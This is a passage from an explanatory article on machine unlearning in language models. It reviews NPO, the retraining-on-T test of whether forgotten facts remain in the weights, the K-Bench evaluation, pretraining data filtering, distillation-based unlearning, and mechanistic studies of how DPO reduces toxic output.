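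Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\big], \quad \text{where } r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is a text to forget, and $r$ is the ratio of its current probability to its probability before unlearning. The gradient of the loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely, which weakens the penalty, much as in DPO. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

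Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built on the biographies of 200 invented authors. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of the authors, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. They measured success by comparing the model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the biographies. Two models can produce similar outputs from very different weights, so this comparison does not test whether the knowledge was removed.

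### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. Unlearning removes the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

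Penalties can easily overshoot this target. If the unlearned model gave "1948" a probability of 0.01 and "1949" a probability of 0.99, it would almost always answer wrongly, and anyone who knew about the unlearning could identify the right answer by the abnormally low probability that Roger describes.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test. They take facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then randomly split the facts into two sets, T and V, retrain the unlearned model on T, and test it on V, a method they call retraining on T (RTT). Since T contains no information about V, if the retrained model answers V correctly, the unlearned model must still have had those answers in its weights. If unlearning mostly gave the model a general tendency to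 get such questions wrong, retraining on T should undo that tendency for V as well.

The password experiment has the same structure, with the 2,432 useful-negative passwords as T and the 128 held-out-negative passwords as V. Training on T made the model slightly more likely to generate the passwords in V. But an unlearned model first learned the facts in V through ordinary training rather than penalties, so there is far more knowledge to recover.

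Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Years asks for the dates of major events of the 20th century.
- MMLU is a broad exam-style benchmark, which they regrouped into ten categories with little overlap.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, which they selected to avoid shared information.
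- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. The model could not know these, so they taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning.

In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The researchers compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the facts to forget with ordinary training on material to keep. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They limited the strength of each method so that accuracy on the material to keep fell by no more than 5%. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so that the result would not depend on one format.

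For facts from pretraining, RTT recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method. This recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so the rate would be above zero even if no knowledge were recovered. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 70%, about 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. On either measure, most of the information was still there. RTT restored much of the forgotten knowledge even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Years so heavily that accuracy on other material dropped to 25%.

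### The random birthdays

The birthdays gave the opposite result for two of the three methods. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. The original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the unlearned model's accuracy on V was also below 35%. Guessing scores 25%, and a model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger estimate that their accuracies have a statistical uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays completely. RMU did not remove them completely, since its recovery rate stayed high.

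They guess that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, and the result was sensitive to its details. In an earlier version, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and RTT did recover the information. The finding reversed after a reviewer's question led them to replace the duplicates. It is unclear why so few duplicates had such a large effect.

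If facts learned late are easier to remove, unlearning may work better in some of the cases that worried Roger. A bug that a model discovers during reinforcement learning is more like the birthdays than the founding date of the WHO, which appears many times in pretraining data. But research on unlearning often uses invented facts taught by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, and Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

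To check that RTT could find hidden birthdays, the researchers built a model in which the birthdays were certain to remain. They froze the second half of the layers while teaching the model the birthdays, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, so unlearning could not change the layers that held the birthdays. Roger had used similar freezing in the password experiment to force the model to store its passwords early in the network. The birthday model also had to keep other birthdays, so it could not refuse all questions about birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and RTT quickly brought it back to 83%, about the same as the 82% on the birthdays the model was meant to keep.

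This makes it more plausible that the birthdays in the main experiment were really gone, since RTT found them when they were still in the model. But a low score after RTT is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high score is that it remains. Deeb and Roger note that RTT might fail if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others. The test also takes a lot of resources. It needs facts that can't be inferred from one another, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where examples always overlap. Deeb and Roger add that safety may not require removal if developers can make the information hard enough to reach.

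### Later evaluations and K-Bench

In September 2026, *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues) tested twenty published unlearning methods on three models and found none that demonstrably removed a secret from the weights. The models had learned the secrets through fine-tuning: the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people. They had to forget 1,000 of the people and remember the rest.

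In a separate comparison of five methods, the researchers included a model trained only on the people to be remembered. The table gives the results for four of the methods on two of the models. Recall measures how much of a secret the model writes when asked, and forced choice is the share of questions where it chooses the true answer over three false ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Llama-3.1-8B: forced choice | Llama-3.1-8B: general utility | Mistral-7B: forced choice | Mistral-7B: general utility |
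|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Never taught these secrets | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

On Llama, NPO left the model useful but still able to recognise nearly every secret. Gradient ascent stopped the model from writing the secrets only by ruining it, and even then it chose the right answer more than half the time. The models that never learned the secrets scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because their training made the false options look familiar, so their scores are a better baseline than 25%.

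On Mistral, NPO came much closer to removal but appears to have overshot. Yu and colleagues also ran a membership inference test, which looks for unusually likely texts. Its AUROC was 0.99 before unlearning and 0.21 afterwards, compared with 0.54 for the model that was never taught the secrets. The test did worse than chance after unlearning because the penalty had made the secrets unusually unlikely. An attacker who reversed its verdicts would therefore score 0.79.

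Although these secrets came from fine-tuning, like the birthdays, K-Bench doesn't necessarily contradict Deeb and Roger's finding that such facts can be removed, because the conditions differed. Deeb and Roger tuned the strength of each method, while Yu and colleagues gave their five methods the same training budget. The material to keep in the main birthday experiment was exam questions on unrelated subjects, whereas in K-Bench it was the same kind of record about other people, which is probably much harder to separate from the records to forget. Deeb and Roger's model with frozen layers faced a similar task, and they needed many attempts before unlearning worked at all.

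K-Bench also measures leakage rather than removal. It runs each model as an agent that can search and use tools, and counts a secret as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool use, answer or later summary. Before any unlearning, Llama revealed 15% of the secrets in its final answers, but 68% when summaries were also counted. The most successful approach overall leaves the weights unchanged. It detects questions about the people to be forgotten and garbles their names before the question reaches the model. On Mistral it scored 0.91 out of 1, higher than the 0.87 of the model that never learned the secrets, although every secret was still in the weights.

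Many of the twenty methods failed because the resulting model could no longer work reliably as an agent, which happened in 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model. One method, FLAT, stopped Llama from revealing any secret word for word, even when the questions were rephrased, but Yu and colleagues do not count this as proof of removal. They conclude that no method demonstrably worked, which is a weaker claim than saying that every method left the secrets in place.

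### Filtering the data and distilling the model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning potentially dangerous biology, instead of suppressing the knowledge afterwards. They filtered text on the subject out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and still took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

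The filtered models showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. This test is harder than RTT in one respect, because the further training could reteach the subject as well as uncover knowledge the model had kept.

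Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false biology, hoping to reduce the models' knowledge further, but this often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. A filter also has to identify the unwanted text before training starts, so it could not catch a bug that the model discovers for itself during reinforcement learning.

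Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another's output probabilities, offers a way to remove knowledge after a model has been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a model of 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean, and a second that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the English model's on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs, it had unlearned Korean. But when they trained it on Korean again, it picked up the language much faster than the English model did. A student with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same English model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

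The two students had learned to give the same outputs, so the difference between them must come from what their weights already contained. This is probably the cleanest evidence that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still carry traces of it. It also suggests that those traces could be removed by applying an ordinary unlearning method and then distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one.

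Training a new model takes a lot of computation, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights with shrinkage and random noise, then repairs them by distillation. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned and the more computation the repair took. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. These results come from small models and simple tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

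Distillation removes hidden knowledge more effectively than it removes the traces of a training penalty. The student is trained to copy the unlearned model's probabilities, so if that model assigns a secret an abnormally low probability, the student may learn to do the same.

### What DPO changes when it reduces toxic output

Safety fine-tuning usually aims to change behaviour, not to delete facts, but it also raises the question of whether it removes the abilities it suppresses. An early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a model with 355 million weights, write less toxic text. The average toxicity of its output, scored by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

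They then looked for the change inside the network. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and an active neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less. The researchers identified 128 neurons whose vectors promoted insults and obscenities. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the network. But small changes elsewhere added up and made the 128 neurons less active. The researchers concluded that the capability was "not removed, but rather bypassed".

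*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) showed that quieter toxic neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. The researchers took four models before DPO and set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT2-medium and as little as 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, and the others shifted in a way that increased it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Adjusting all four groups together produced between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction, depending on the model. The figure can exceed 100%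 because the adjustment leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity.

Yang and colleagues corrected the explanation of how DPO works, but they too found that the weights hardly moved. This fits suppression better than removal, but it isn't conclusive, because the same tiny changes were enough to halve the toxicity. Deeb and Roger's definition doesn't help decide between the two, because writing insults is an ability with no single secret answer $Y$ whose trace one could look for in the weights.

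*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou et al., 2026) introduces REPO, a method that aims to change the model's internal state directly. REPO trains a small classifier to detect from that state whether a token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. At the same time, it trains the model so that the classifier cannot tell the two apart, while keeping the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. In GPT2-small, toxicity on prompts like those in training was 0.096 after REPO, compared with 0.139 after NPO and 0.151 after DPO.

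Those figures describe outputs, so they cannot show that REPO erased anything. Comparisons of the models' internal states are more relevant, and they show that REPO makes deeper changes than DPO or NPO, concentrated in neurons associated with toxicity. But the classifier used only the last layer before the output, so earlier layers may still represent toxicity even if the classifier can no longer detect it.
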